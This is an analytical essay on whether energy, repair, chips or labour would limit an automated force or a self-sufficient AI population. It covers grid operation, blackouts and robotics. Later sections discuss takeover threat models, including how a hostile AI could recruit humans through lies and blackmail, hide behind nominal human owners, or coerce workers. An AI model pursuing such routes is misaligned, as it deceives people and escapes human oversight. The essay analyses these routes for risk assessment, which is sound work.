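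Comparing on-site workers per megawatt of capacity also favours plants that often stand idle or run at low output, such as solar farms, which deliver about 23% of their capacity on average. Per megawatt delivered, gas needs the fewest on-site workers (0.07), followed by hydro (0.09), solar (0.10), wind (0.14), coal (0.34) and nuclear (0.58).

### What keeps a grid up

The grid might fail before most of its plants did. Una guesses that scattered blackouts would begin within four to six hours of people leaving, and that most of the United States and Canada would be dark within 24 hours. Today's grid has more wind and solar power and better software, so the times could be quite different.

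| Task | Time available or needed | Who does it now |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing | Seconds | Automatic controllers |
| Protection | Fractions of a second | Automatic relays |
| Dispatch | Minutes to a day | Software proposes, people decide |
| Line repair | Hours to weeks | Crews |
| Transformer replacement | Weeks with a spare, often years without | Crews and factories |
| Black start | Hours to days | Mostly people |

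Balancing means matching generation to demand at every moment. If demand exceeds generation, the spinning generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its target (50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America). Controllers at the plants respond within seconds by letting more steam, gas or water into the turbines. A central computer then sends the plants new output targets every few seconds.

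Protective relays limit the damage from faults. When a tree touches a line, they detect the surge and open circuit breakers, typically within about a tenth of a second. If the grid's frequency keeps falling, other relays cut off groups of customers to save the rest of the system.

Dispatchers choose which plants run and how much power each one produces. Software can calculate the cheapest safe schedule every few minutes, but people still schedule maintenance and handle situations that the software doesn't cover. AI has begun to do similar control-room work at refineries.

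To repair a power line, a crew has to find the break, clear fallen trees and hang or splice heavy cable, often in the weather that caused the damage. Replacing a large transformer is harder because it can weigh 200 tonnes or more. The crew has to disconnect it, drain its oil and haul it away on a special vehicle, then install and test another.

Black start means restarting a power system after a total outage without outside electricity. Most large plants need power for their pumps and fans before they can generate any. Operators therefore begin with a plant that can start without outside power, often a dam or a small turbine, and use it to send power along a line to a larger plant. They reconnect customers in small blocks to keep the system balanced. This process creates several islands of power, which operators join once the frequencies match.

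A grid is much easier to restart if part of it survives. The North American blackout of August 2003 shut down more than 265 power plants, but operators kept an island of nearly 6,000 megawatts running in western New York and later used it to help restart the rest. Una credits human intervention with preserving that island.

### Living in the control room in 2020

The pandemic showed how few people it takes to run a grid from its control room. On 23 March 2020, 37 volunteers moved into trailers at the two control centres of New York's grid operator, NYISO, and stayed for eight weeks, according to its *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026). They were 31 operators, two managers, two facilities staff and two caterers. Daily Energy Insider's *In isolation, NYISO volunteers work to keep power running* reports that seven were on duty at a time, in 12-hour shifts. Demand peaked at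 around 15,000 megawatts, or more than 2,000 megawatts for each person on duty.

Other operators took similar steps. *Operating the Power Grid During a Pandemic* (Chen, Bryson and colleagues, 2022) reports that PJM, which runs the grid in part of the eastern United States, isolated a group of dispatchers for 11 weeks in 2020 and did so again the following winter. PJM also turned its training simulator into a third control room. Some European operators kept staff inside the control room with no outside contact.

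Grid operators took these measures because they couldn't easily replace their staff. In Greentech Media's *New York's Coronavirus Threat Pushes Grid Operators to Work and Live*, an operations manager said the job requires months of training on a system that updates tens of thousands of data points every six seconds. He said the work consists of looking for abnormalities and preparing for the next worst thing that could happen. Software is well suited to reading that much data, but in 2020 no grid operator trusted it enough to send the staff home.

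The isolated teams still depended on people outside. Suppliers restocked the New York trailers, and plant workers and line crews kept working elsewhere. The isolated operators could direct repairs but needed others to make them. Low demand during lockdown also raised voltages, so the New York operators had to spend more time keeping them within safe limits. Five years later, high voltage caused a blackout across Spain and Portugal.

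### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, in Europe's worst blackout for over 20 years. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, traced the collapse to a fast rise in voltage that disconnected one group of generators after another, but found no single cause.

Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which flows back and forth between generators and other equipment without delivering net energy. A surplus raises the voltage. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can absorb some of the surplus.

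By 12:32, Spanish and French operators had successfully damped two episodes of unstable power flows. Their measures left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the sequence that followed:

- From 12:32:00, large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts. Spanish rules tied the reactive power they absorbed to their output, so they absorbed less and the voltage rose.
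- At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected 355 megawatts of generation.
- At 12:33:16, two substations near Badajoz lost 727 megawatts, and over the next two seconds another 928 megawatts disconnected across several regions.
- At 12:33:24, the last link to France disconnected, and the system collapsed.

Spain's grid operators could not act quickly enough to stop the blackout of 28 April 2025. They switched shunt reactors, which lower the voltage, by hand, and had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the voltage was low. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) shows that about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and the operators had no time to connect the rest. The report recommends automatic switching.

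But automatic equipment also drove the collapse. Protection devices at some plants disconnected them at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and some acted without the usual delay. The automatic system for cutting off customers worked as designed, but its designers had planned for a shortage of generation, not for high voltage. More automation would probably have helped if somebody had chosen the right settings and checked them.

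Restarting the grid took much longer and relied far more on people. Operators worked outwards from plants capable of a black start and inwards from the links to France and Morocco. Several local restarts failed, including those in Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to re-energise those regions from neighbouring areas. Portugal had its grid back by 00:22, almost 12 hours after the collapse. Spain's national grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had energised every substation on the main network by 04:00 and restored 99.95% of demand by 07:00 (Red Eléctrica, 2025).

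One of the investigation's leaders called this "quite rapid", according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*. Some black-start plants had trouble starting, telephones failed at power plants and local networks, and rooftop solar that operators could neither see nor control destabilised the fragile islands of restored grid. The investigators recommend realistic black-start tests every three years and at least 24 hours of backup communications. An automated operator could send commands without telephones, but it would need working data links to every switch. There might also be no intact neighbouring grid to restart from.

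Solar and wind farms may eventually make black starts easier. Most use inverters that follow a voltage the grid already provides, so they shut down when the grid does. Newer inverters can create that voltage themselves. When a transformer failed at a site run by NREL, a U.S. energy laboratory, researchers restarted the site with its own solar and wind equipment, according to Scientific American's *Dead Power Grid Revived with Solar and Wind, Not Diesel*. Colleagues had expected the substation repair to take weeks and had suggested a large diesel generator. The site is tiny compared with Spain's grid, and experts were there to manage the restart.

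### Repairing Ukraine's grid

Unlike Spain's operators, who only had to restart their grid, Ukraine's have also had to rebuild theirs since Russia began large-scale attacks on the power system in October 2022. An attack on 23 November 2022 blacked out most of the country and disconnected every nuclear plant under Ukrainian control. The grid operator, Ukrenergo, was meeting about half of demand by the evening of 24 November and about 70% the next morning. Most of the power stations could still run, and crews could route electricity around much of the damage.

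Damage to the power stations themselves has taken far longer to repair. Attacks in spring 2024 knocked out about 9,000 megawatts of Ukraine's generation, roughly half of the previous winter's peak demand. The state company Centrenergo had restored part of its coal plants by autumn 2025, but an attack that November stopped all of its generation again. In January 2026 an attack cut off heating to about 6,000 apartment buildings in Kyiv. Crews reconnected most of them within days, but an attack on 20 January cut off about 5,600, most for the second time that month.

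Repair speed matters less when attacks come more often than crews can finish repairs, as at the Leuna fuel plant in 1944. Repair work is also dangerous, and the war has killed more than 150 Ukrainian energy workers. Replacing them with robots would save lives, but the robots would have to repair the same kind of unpredictable damage seen at Russia's refineries.

Ukraine has depended heavily on spare equipment from abroad. A new large transformer can take years to arrive, so the grid operator, Ukrenergo, has relied on stocks and donations. Lithuania donated the equipment from a closed power station in Vilnius. Moving about 2,400 tonnes of it took nearly 150 shipments over 11 months.

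Spreading generation over many small sites reduces the loss from any one attack. Ukraine has added small gas engines, solar panels and batteries, including 200 megawatts of batteries that the energy company DTEK began operating at six sites in 2025. Small units are also easier to transport and replace. But a hundred gas engines at a hundred sites need more travelling mechanics than one large turbine, so spreading them out makes maintenance harder to automate.

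### Military bases and data centres with their own power

American military bases buy nearly all their electricity from the civilian grid. U.S. law requires that, by the end of fiscal year 2030, the power for each base's critical missions be available at least 99.9% of the time, which allows just under nine hours without power a year. The Army also requires its bases to be able to sustain critical missions for 14 days after losing their outside supply.

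A base that needs 10 megawatts for its critical missions would use 3,360 megawatt-hours in 14 days. The Army's 60-kilowatt generators would burn about 960,000 litres of diesel to produce that, or 32 large tanker loads. They would also need an oil change during those 336 hours of running. Even with full fuel tanks, the base would need mechanics before the 14 days were over, unless its generators had larger oil tanks or ran in rotation.

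The Pentagon disconnects bases from the grid to test whether they can run on their own power, which engineers call islanding. In April 2019 the Army cut the power to Fort Bragg in North Carolina for about 12 hours without warning. Exercises like this have found generators that don't start, worn-out backup batteries, and important buildings that depend on unprotected equipment elsewhere. People can often work around such problems during an outage, but at an automated base the problems would need to be found beforehand, and frequent islanding tests are probably the best way to do that.

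Some bases have a power station as well as scattered generators. The 50-megawatt station at Schofield Barracks in Hawaii can run on several fuels and start without the grid. It normally serves the civilian grid, but the Army has first claim on its power in an emergency. The microreactors planned for five U.S. bases would give those bases a similar local supply.

AI companies are also building their own power plants, mainly because grid connections take too long. xAI installed gas turbines at its Memphis site, and the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, has a gas plant of about 360 megawatts. Gas plants also need few workers. The New Carlisle data centre would draw 1,240 megawatts at full capacity. At Jenson and colleagues' staffing rates, a gas plant large enough to supply it would need about 50 people on site, and a nuclear plant would need about 675. Solar would need about 130 people,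 5,300 megawatts of panels, a very large battery and roughly 100 square kilometres of land.

A private gas plant still depends on the grid if its pipeline uses grid-powered pumps and controls. In February 2021, power cuts in Texas shut down some of the gas equipment that supplied the state's power stations, which made the electricity shortage worse. Few data centres could store much gas on site. Diesel or batteries could cover an interruption of hours or days, but in a longer one the data centre would need the pipeline restored or another source of power.

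### Robots on solar farms and power lines

In power industry construction, robots have made the most progress on solar farms. In 2025 the Chinese company Leapting reportedly used a robot to mount almost 10,000 panels at a 350-megawatt solar farm in Australia. At about 600 watts a panel, that is about 6 megawatts, or under 2% of the site's capacity. The American power company AES had reportedly used its Maximo robots to install 100 megawatts at its Bellefield site in California by early 2026.

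Solar installation robots pick up heavy panels, line them up with cameras and place them on frames at around one panel a minute. People still bring the panels, supervise the robots and do most of the wiring. Other machines can drive the supporting steel posts into the ground. Building a solar farm involves repeating the same few tasks thousands of times on open, fairly level land, so the remaining jobs are better candidates for automation than most construction work.

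Automated inspection is also well advanced. Drones photograph power lines and wind turbine blades, and robots like those at refineries patrol substations. Some utilities launch drones from permanent boxes, so no pilot has to visit the site. Repair crews then fix the faults that the drones and robots find.

Robots do a few repairs on live power lines. In China, robots mounted on lift trucks strip insulation and connect wires on local networks while workers supervise from the ground. Hydro-Québec in Canada has developed robots that travel along high-voltage lines to inspect them and make small repairs. These jobs are repetitive, and the danger of electrocution justifies paying for a robot. Crews still rebuild lines after storms because that work is far less predictable.

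At the damaged Fukushima nuclear plant, remotely operated equipment retrieved less than a gram of melted fuel in November 2024 and a smaller sample in April 2025, out of an estimated 880 tonnes. Radiation, darkness and narrow access make this work far harder than normal maintenance, but the slow progress is still a reason not to assume that robots could rescue a large reactor after people had left.

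### Replacing what wears out

According to Bank of America analysts cited in Fortune (2025), U.S. utilities spent $63 billion on replacing and upgrading power lines and related equipment in 2024, or 67% of their total spending on such equipment. They spent $32 billion on new lines and substations. If repairs continued but replacement stopped, the grid would still deteriorate.

Power plants last for decades. Jenson and colleagues assume lifetimes of 60 years for nuclear plants, 50 for hydro, 40 for coal and gas, 35 for solar, 25 for wind and 20 for batteries. Solar panels are usually guaranteed for 25 to 30 years and lose about half a percent of their output each year, so a 35-year-old panel would still produce about 84% of its original power. Their inverters often need replacing after 10 to 15 years.

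Building a solar farm takes far more labour than running it on site. EPA's figures imply about 10,600 job-years of U.S. labour to build each new gigawatt. At Jenson and colleagues' staffing rate, 35 years of on-site operation would take about 840. EPA's broader count raises that to 10,000, so maintenance could need about as much work as construction. These counts exclude workers abroad, who made about 88% of the panels installed in the United States in 2022. A gigawatt of nuclear power takes about 22,000 job-years to build and equip, and nearly 33,000 to operate for 60 years.

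An automated force could easily install replacement solar panels, but making them would be difficult. Maintaining the 5,300 megawatts of solar for a data centre like New Carlisle would mean replacing about 150 megawatts a year, or 830 500-watt panels a day. One robot mounting a panel a minute could install that many in 14 hours.

The energy needed to make them is unlikely to be the problem. The energy payback time of a panel is

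payback time = energy used to make it / energy it delivers each year

Making and installing a solar panel takes roughly 1 kilowatt-hour of electricity, or its equivalent in fuel, for each watt of capacity. This is a round assumption, and older factories used more. In Kyiv, a panel laid flat delivers about 0.92 kilowatt-hours per watt each year after losses, so it takes about 13 months to generate as much energy as was used to make and install it. Over 35 years it delivers roughly 30 times that amount. A panel in a sunny desert could generate the same amount in seven months.

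Adding a 2-kilowatt-hour battery, which takes about 600 kilowatt-hours to make, to each kilowatt of panels would lengthen the energy payback time in Kyiv to 21 months. The energy return would still be high enough for rapid growth. Without batteries, a force that used all its solar power to make more panels could in principle double its number of panels in about nine months. Real factories couldn't expand nearly that fast, so machinery and materials would limit growth well before energy did.

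A solar panel begins as quartz, which a furnace turns into crude silicon. A chemical plant refines the silicon to very high purity, and other factories melt it, grow it into crystals and saw the crystals into wafers less than a millimetre thick. Machines then turn the wafers into solar cells, wire the cells together and seal them behind glass. Making panels also requires aluminium, silver, plastics and replacement parts for every machine involved. China has more than 80% of the world's capacity at each main manufacturing stage. Many of these factories are already highly automated, but people still maintain the equipment and solve production problems.

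Battery factories need similar precision, and they depend on mines and chemical plants for lithium, graphite and other materials. Transformers use simpler technology, but they may be harder to replace quickly. Their cores need a special steel that few companies make. Workers still wind and assemble much of a large transformer by hand, because each order tends to be different. Buyers have recently waited two to four years for the largest ones.

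An automated force could avoid some of that wait by generating electricity near the point of use. Small local networks run at lower voltages and use smaller transformers, which factories can make to a standard design and a force can stockpile by the hundred. A data centre beside its own power plant needs no long-distance lines, though a one-gigawatt centre would still need some very large transformers.

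## The argument that energy is the hardest link, premise by premise

Anyone who thinks energy would stop an automated force can point to all this repair and replacement work, but it doesn't settle the matter alone. The full argument has five premises:

1. An automated force stops soon after its energy stops.
2. Stored energy only delays this.
3. Producing and delivering energy needs human work that machines cannot yet do.
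4. The force cannot switch to energy sources that need much less of that work.
5. No other input is harder to secure without people.

If the first four premises are true, a force without people eventually runs out of energy. The last premise is needed to show that energy is the hardest input, because the force might have even more trouble getting chips. The premise that machines stop without energy will always be true, but the one about human work could become false as robots improve.

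### Machines stop sooner than soldiers

A loss of energy would affect an automated force sooner than it does a human army. A soldier with 10 kilograms of body fat carries about 90 kilowatt-hours, enough in principle for 19 days at 4,000 kilocalories a day, though he would be weak long before then. A humanoid robot with a 2-kilowatt-hour battery stops after four or five hours. Infantry can also still walk, dig and hold a trench after their trucks run out of fuel.

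Some weapons barely need energy, though. A sensor drawing one watt could run for almost twelve weeks on the robot's battery, with a charged attack drone waiting beside it. Naval mines already work like this. A force that only had to keep an enemy off a strip of land might stay dangerous for months after its last delivery, but it couldn't advance or replace what it had fired, and it would lose any planning its servers did. So the premise is sound for a force that has to move or compute on a large scale, but weak for one that only has to wait.

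### A year's fuel in four tanks

A force may not need its energy to last forever. In the U.S. Army's planning scenario, a brigade uses 6,850 gallons of fuel a day. Twenty such brigades would use 50 million gallons (about 189,000 cubic metres) a year, which would fit in four storage tanks of 50,000 cubic metres each. Untreated diesel keeps for roughly a year, and longer if someone keeps water out of it and adds stabiliser.

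An enemy could burn four large fuel tanks in a night, so the force would have to spread its fuel over hundreds of small ones, each needing some looking after. Even so, few attackers plan for a war of conquest to last more than a year, and a force that wins early may capture refineries with the workers still in them.

A data centre can't do the same. At full capacity, New Carlisle would use almost 30,000 megawatt-hours a day, including cooling. Army generators would burn about 8.4 million litres of diesel a day to supply that, so the fuel that runs twenty brigades for a year would run it for about three weeks. As the premise claims, stored energy only delays the end for an AI population that wants to live indefinitely, but the delay could be long enough for an army with finished software on its machines to win.

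### Heninger's case that killing everyone is suicide

The best-known defence of the claim about human work is an essay by Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts. He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who had suggested that losing to a powerful AI could look like everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. Heninger accepts that humans could lose this way, but argues that the AI would lose too, because it would have killed the people who run the power plants, replace the parts and make the chips.

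He considers the reply that a sufficiently capable AI could work out how to do all this itself. He says it might, but until it had tried, it would be staking its future on untested skills. Good robot hands wouldn't remove the risk, since most people have good hands and still find it hard to learn a trade.

The AI could practise maintaining an electric grid first, but Heninger thinks people would notice. It is much easier to tell whether a very intelligent system is running its own grid than whether it is lying about its goals. Heninger admits that his argument fails if the AI doesn't care about surviving. But an AI with no long-term goals would have less reason to seize the world's resources.

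A commenter on the essay objects that it never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side and so overlooks obvious partial solutions. That seems fair, because an AI that had just killed everyone would not have to keep a continent's grid running. It would need only enough power for itself, and it would inherit everyone's equipment. The United States has more than 100,000 megawatts of solar panels, about twenty times what a data centre like New Carlisle would need. The panels would keep working for years, but somebody would have to rewire them, move batteries and replace inverters.

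Heninger makes a good case that an AI with long-term goals wouldn't kill everyone before it had enough capable robots. But he doesn't show that such robots are far off, which is the part of the argument that matters most for an automated force.

### The last 1 per cent of the work

Cotra and Lee argue about this point. Lee thinks robots will do 95 to 99% of many jobs, with a person nearby to do the rest. Simple machines bolted to the floor are cheaper and sturdier than humanoids, so it will pay to keep them and hire someone to bring them parts. The remaining work is also scattered. If industry needs something from a mine in Chile, he says, a person has to be at that mine.

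An energy system needs many more workers when the work is scattered across many sites. Imagine a grid with 5,000 substations and small power plants, each of which needs one hour a week of work that machines can't do. That is 5,000 hours a week, or 125 full-time jobs. But suppose the work is unpredictable, someone has to arrive within an hour, and one post can cover ten sites. The grid then needs 500 posts. Staffing each one around the clock takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, so the grid needs at least 2,100 people, who would spend most of their time waiting.

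Cotra replies that general-purpose robots will automate many of these leftover tasks together. Programmers once automated arithmetic and chess separately, each with its own method, but language models learned to code, write essays and converse at about the same time because companies trained them on a very broad range of text. She expects the same for physical work. A robot that found an unfamiliar fault could read the manual, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

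In the imaginary grid, 500 such robots could replace the 2,100 people, since robots can sit idle and need no shifts. Her reply deals very well with the scattering if the robots are good enough. The main disagreement is over whether they will be.

Cotra thinks humanoid robots are of little use today mainly because their control software is poor. Lee also doubts that the robots' bodies are good enough. The human hand has an enormous number of touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift something without crushing it. The human body also heals and can work for decades, while a prototype robot may need repair after a few days.

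He has watched simpler machines spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that travel at four miles an hour, were already delivering lunch. They worked well and he could see no breakthrough they still needed, yet they still aren't everywhere. He suspects that reliability, maintenance labour and thin profits have held them back.

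Thin profits say little about war, because an army will happily run a robot that loses money. Maintenance labour is a better argument, since no budget can make up for robots that spend all their time repairing one another. If a robot works w hours between failures and each repair takes r hours of robot labour, including the labour in the spare parts, then

useful share of robot labour = 1 − r/w

A robot that works 20 hours a day and fails once a week works 140 hours between failures. If each repair takes 10 hours of robot labour, the fleet has 93% of its labour left for other work. If each takes 70 hours, it has half left, and if each takes 140, it has none. A robot that breaks every week might therefore be tolerable if robots could fix it quickly. Lee similarly says that an AI that needed only a thousand bodies could keep repairing and replacing them, but he thinks a whole industrial society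 would need tens of millions.

### How many robots the power plants would need

The numbers for energy alone are smaller. American power plants employ about 123,000 people on site, who together work roughly 4.9 million hours a week. About 35,000 robots could cover those hours if they matched the workers' skill and speed and ran 20 hours a day. This estimate leaves out line crews, outside contractors, refineries and the robots' own repairs, so the true figure would be several times higher.

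The world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI by Denain and Rivière (2026). They think that if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work at the end of 2027, factories could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million if the supply of parts grew quickly. Most of the delay would come from building factories, which takes 6 to 9 months at best in China and two years or more in most Western countries.

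Battery supply would not limit the production of humanoid robots. The world makes about 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries a year, and a million humanoids would need around 0.1% of that. The first limit would be the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Existing output would support about 500,000 humanoids a year if no other industry used any. Work such as replacing a pump seal might require robots with very dexterous hands, which could need three times as many reducers or more. Existing output would then support fewer than 170,000 a year.

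These estimates all assume ordinary human factory workers. Still, they suggest that within several years factories could supply all the robots an energy system would need. The robots' skill and durability are bigger obstacles than their number.

### The two forecasts

In January 2026 Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. In their debate, Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he put the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

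Both forecasts cover the whole chain of mines, chip factories, power plants and robots, so neither is a forecast for energy alone. Machines could take over a gas plant long before they could make the chips that control it. But they couldn't run the whole chain without also running the power plants, so Cotra's dates imply that the claim about human work will probably be false by early 2036.

She is confident partly because she expects companies to adopt the technology quickly. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI could do the work, because the industry is lightly regulated and keen on new technology. That description fits chip designers better than electric utilities, which still need licensed operators for their reactors. AI companies can get around slow utilities by building their own plants,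 but the refineries and the public grid would probably change more slowly than she expects.

*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) gives a much longer estimate. It lists 21 technologies that an AI would need to survive without people, including sustainable energy supply, self-repair and spare parts, and concludes that complete independence could take more than a century at the current level of technology. But Yamakawa got the difficulty ratings by asking language models, on a scale where the hardest level already meant "over a century". The list is useful, but this method gives very little reason to trust the estimate.

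### What solar and batteries can't move

The premise that the force can't switch to easier energy sources is weak for fixed sites and light vehicles, which can run on solar power and batteries.

Long-range aircraft are the clearest exception. A battery-powered aircraft can fly roughly

R = (e/g) × η × (L/D) × b

where e is the energy in each kilogram of battery, g is the acceleration due to gravity, η is the share of the battery's energy that becomes thrust, L/D is the ratio of lift to drag and b is the battery's share of the take-off weight. At 200 watt-hours per kilogram, e/g is about 73 kilometres.

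A battery-powered drone shaped like the Shahed would have a range of about 160 kilometres, assuming plausible values of 0.7 for η, 8 for L/D and 0.4 for b. Ukrainian intelligence estimates the petrol-powered Shahed's range at 1,800 to 2,500 kilometres. A slender aircraft with an L/D of 20, an η of 0.75 and half its weight in batteries could fly about 550 kilometres. Doubling the energy in the battery would double both ranges, but the battery-powered Shahed would still fall far short of the petrol version.

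Heavy ground vehicles have a similar problem, since a battery to match an Abrams tank's fuel would weigh about 25 tonnes. A force could give up most liquid fuel if it defended its own territory with small machines, but not if it wanted to strike 1,000 kilometres away, cross an ocean or drive tanks across a country.

However, it could stockpile the fuel for some of those missions. A thousand Shahed-type drones a day would burn about 80,000 litres of petrol, or 29,000 cubic metres a year, enough to fill a little over half of one large storage tank. The stock would last much longer if the bases and light vehicles ran on solar power instead of diesel. Tanks, ships and transport aircraft would use it up faster.

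The bigger weakness of solar is that it postpones human work. An automated force that used solar power could avoid much of the labour of operating its energy system and some of the labour of maintaining it, but people would still have to rebuild it.

### Chips, minerals and repair

Inputs other than energy could also be the hardest link. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) gives a sensible way to compare them with energy. How hard a supplier is to do without depends on its market share, but also on how costly it is to switch, how long a new supplier takes to qualify, how much stock the buyer holds and how long new capacity takes to build.

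Energy does well on most of these. Diesel from one refinery works much like diesel from another, and a motor runs the same on electricity from coal or sunlight. Advanced chips do badly, and *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes several stages where no other firm can easily step in. ASML, a Dutch company, has a unique position in extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, is central to making and packaging the chips, and a few Korean and American firms supply the fast memory.

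An atlas by Globaia maps 109 stages in AI's physical supply chain, from raw materials to finished services. It lists 32 of them as chokepoints, where one company, country or site controls most of the world's supply.

The ratings in the table are rough judgements.

| Input | Suppliers | Substitutes | Unwritten know-how | Time before a shortage bites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid power | Thousands of plants | Gas, sun, wind, stored diesel | Moderate, mostly in repair | Seconds to hours |
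| Refined fuel | Hundreds of refineries | Batteries for light machines, few for long-range aircraft | Moderate, high in turnarounds | Days to a year, depending on stocks |
| Advanced AI chips | One or a few firms at several stages | Older chips, smaller models | Very high | Years |
| Minerals | A few countries for several metals | Recycling, redesign | Moderate | Months to years |
| Repair | Millions of skilled people, hardly any machines | Replacing whole units | High, spread over many trades | Weeks to months |

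To show how much chipmaking depends on know-how, Lee imagines that every employee in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it's so profitable, and that a quick enough learner could rediscover the rest. Lee isn't sure that replacing the workers would make a chip factory much more productive, so he sees less incentive for companies to do this.

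Power plants and refineries also depend on unwritten knowledge, but far more people have it, and they work in many countries. If every refinery worker in Germany vanished, French workers could probably restart the plants.

Unlike an energy shortage, a chip shortage takes years to matter. Heninger puts the life of an AI chip at five to seven years. Most chips in use are also young, because companies have been buying so many. If the total has doubled every year, half of the chips are less than a year old and three-quarters are less than two. With a six-year life, three-quarters would still be running four years after the last factory closed. A force can also store chips easily. Launching 100,000 drones a day for a year would take 36.5 million small onboard computers. At 60 grams each, they would weigh about 2,200 tonnes, which one small cargo ship could carry.

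Minerals fall somewhere in between. The IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025) reports that prices have risen sharply for many of the metals used in AI hardware, and that importing regions are turning to recycling and to alliances with producers in Africa and Latin America. An automated force fighting everyone would have no allies to buy from, but it could recycle an enormous amount of abandoned machinery. Scrap already contains refined metal, so recycling usually takes less energy than mining.

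Repair is the hardest link to separate from energy, because energy supplies usually stop when something breaks and isn't repaired. Perfect repair robots would be worth much more to the force than unlimited energy. With unlimited energy but no repair, its trucks, drones and robots would wear out within weeks or months. If it had the repair robots but no special energy supply, it could keep existing power plants and refineries running for years, as long as it had parts and some power to get started.

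That counts heavily against the claim that no other input is harder to secure than energy. A shortage of repair skills would show up first in the energy supply, but it would soon stop everything else.

### Hours, months and years after people leave

The hardest input also changes with time. In the first hours and days it is energy, but machines are also closest to replacing people at that stage, since most of the work is done in control rooms.

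After weeks or months the problem becomes repair. The claim that machines can't yet do the necessary work is at its most convincing here.

After several years, when equipment wears out, advanced chips are probably harder to replace than anything in the energy system. Solar panels and transformers also need complicated factories, but those are easier to copy than the best chip plants. A force that doesn't have to sell its chips might accept much worse ones, or print them with electron-beam machines, which are simpler than ASML's but far slower. Either option would make chips easier to replace, though it would still be hard.

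### People who work for the machines

So far the argument has assumed that the force has nobody to work for it. This is wrong for most automated forces that anyone is likely to build, because they would belong to a state with millions of citizens who could run its refineries. A hostile AI might have workers too, if it could pay, deceive or threaten them.

Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes how AIs with roughly human skills could acquire property and build weapons there. The AIs earn money online, then recruit human allies through lies, blackmail and sincere promises of good treatment later. The allies rent servers and buy property in their own names. Because a human officially owns the site, the authorities have trouble recognizing what it is, and the AIs can use it to build factories, robots and eventually weapons. The essay is explicitly speculative and assumes that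 a very large number of AIs cooperate against humans.

Heninger answers that the AI would need cooperation from all the relevant workers around the world, which is much harder than winning over a chosen few. This is a reasonable point about open coercion, but an AI that hasn't revealed its intentions can buy electricity like any other customer, without having to persuade power engineers of anything.

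Open coercion can also work, at least for a while. Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in March 2022, and its Ukrainian staff kept operating it under occupation. Many later left, and the plant stopped supplying the grid in September 2022. Threatened workers can keep a plant safe and running, but they are likely to leave when they can, and some may sabotage it.

Energy would need relatively few workers. A gas plant large enough to power the New Carlisle data centre needs about 50 people on site. At $200,000 each, their wages would total $10 million a year, a tiny fraction of the data centre's cost. Pipelines, parts factories and refinery turnarounds would need many more people.

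A whole AI population depends on many more people. Cotra guesses that today's AIs depend on tens of millions. She thinks that, with millions of robots, the number might fall to thousands of unskilled workers taking instructions through an earpiece. Lee expects something like this a decade or more before full automation, but he thinks it would still require far more than thousands of workers, and he hopes people would refuse. Cotra cares about the number because it is much easier to coerce a few hundred workers, or to find that many willing ones, than a million.

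Yamakawa points out that AI's dependence on humans gives them bargaining power, so they might deliberately delay AI's ability to sustain itself. He also warns that an AI built to preserve itself could treat the delay as hostile.

### From earpieces to robot factories

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, treats the use of human labour as the first stage of a longer process. Forethought expects AI to automate office and research work before physical work, because data on physical tasks is expensive to gather and robots take time to build. People would keep doing manual jobs under AI direction. They might wear cameras and microphones, get advice as they worked and follow plans that AI revised from minute to minute.

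The note estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Workers would become about twice as productive, companies would be about three times as well run, and the number of people doing manual work would double as office jobs disappeared. Multiplied together, these factors give twelve. The estimate for workers assumes that instructions can bring an average person close to the level of the best, which seems optimistic for a trade like welding but more plausible for diagnosis. A novice with a wrench and an expert advising him through an earpiece could do many of the repairs that now need an experienced mechanic.

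In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and build more robots. The last doubling of the world's robot population took six years. Forethought makes two rough estimates of how fast a fully automated system could double:

- American manufacturing produces $2.6 of value a year for every $5.4 of buildings and equipment, so it could reproduce its own capital in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less. (The note gives both totals in billions and must mean trillions, but the ratio is the same.)
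- A $100,000 humanoid that worked day and night, at twice the average worker's speed, would do $240,000 of work a year and pay for itself in five months. Building new factories quickly would stretch this to between one and two years, and free AI labour might halve it again.

The final estimate is about a year in the main text but "a few years" in the appendix. Forethought calls the work a rough research note, so the longer figure is probably safer to use.

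Robots would put little strain on the energy supply at first. A million humanoids using 10 kilowatt-hours a day would draw an average of about 420 megawatts, less than half of New Carlisle's capacity. After ten doublings they would draw about 430,000 megawatts, nearly as much as the whole United States uses on average, and their factories would need more. Energy supply would therefore have to grow almost as fast as the robots, and Forethought acknowledges that infrastructure that is slow to get cheaper could limit the growth of everything else. Large transformers, which already take a long time to arrive, seem likely to be an example.

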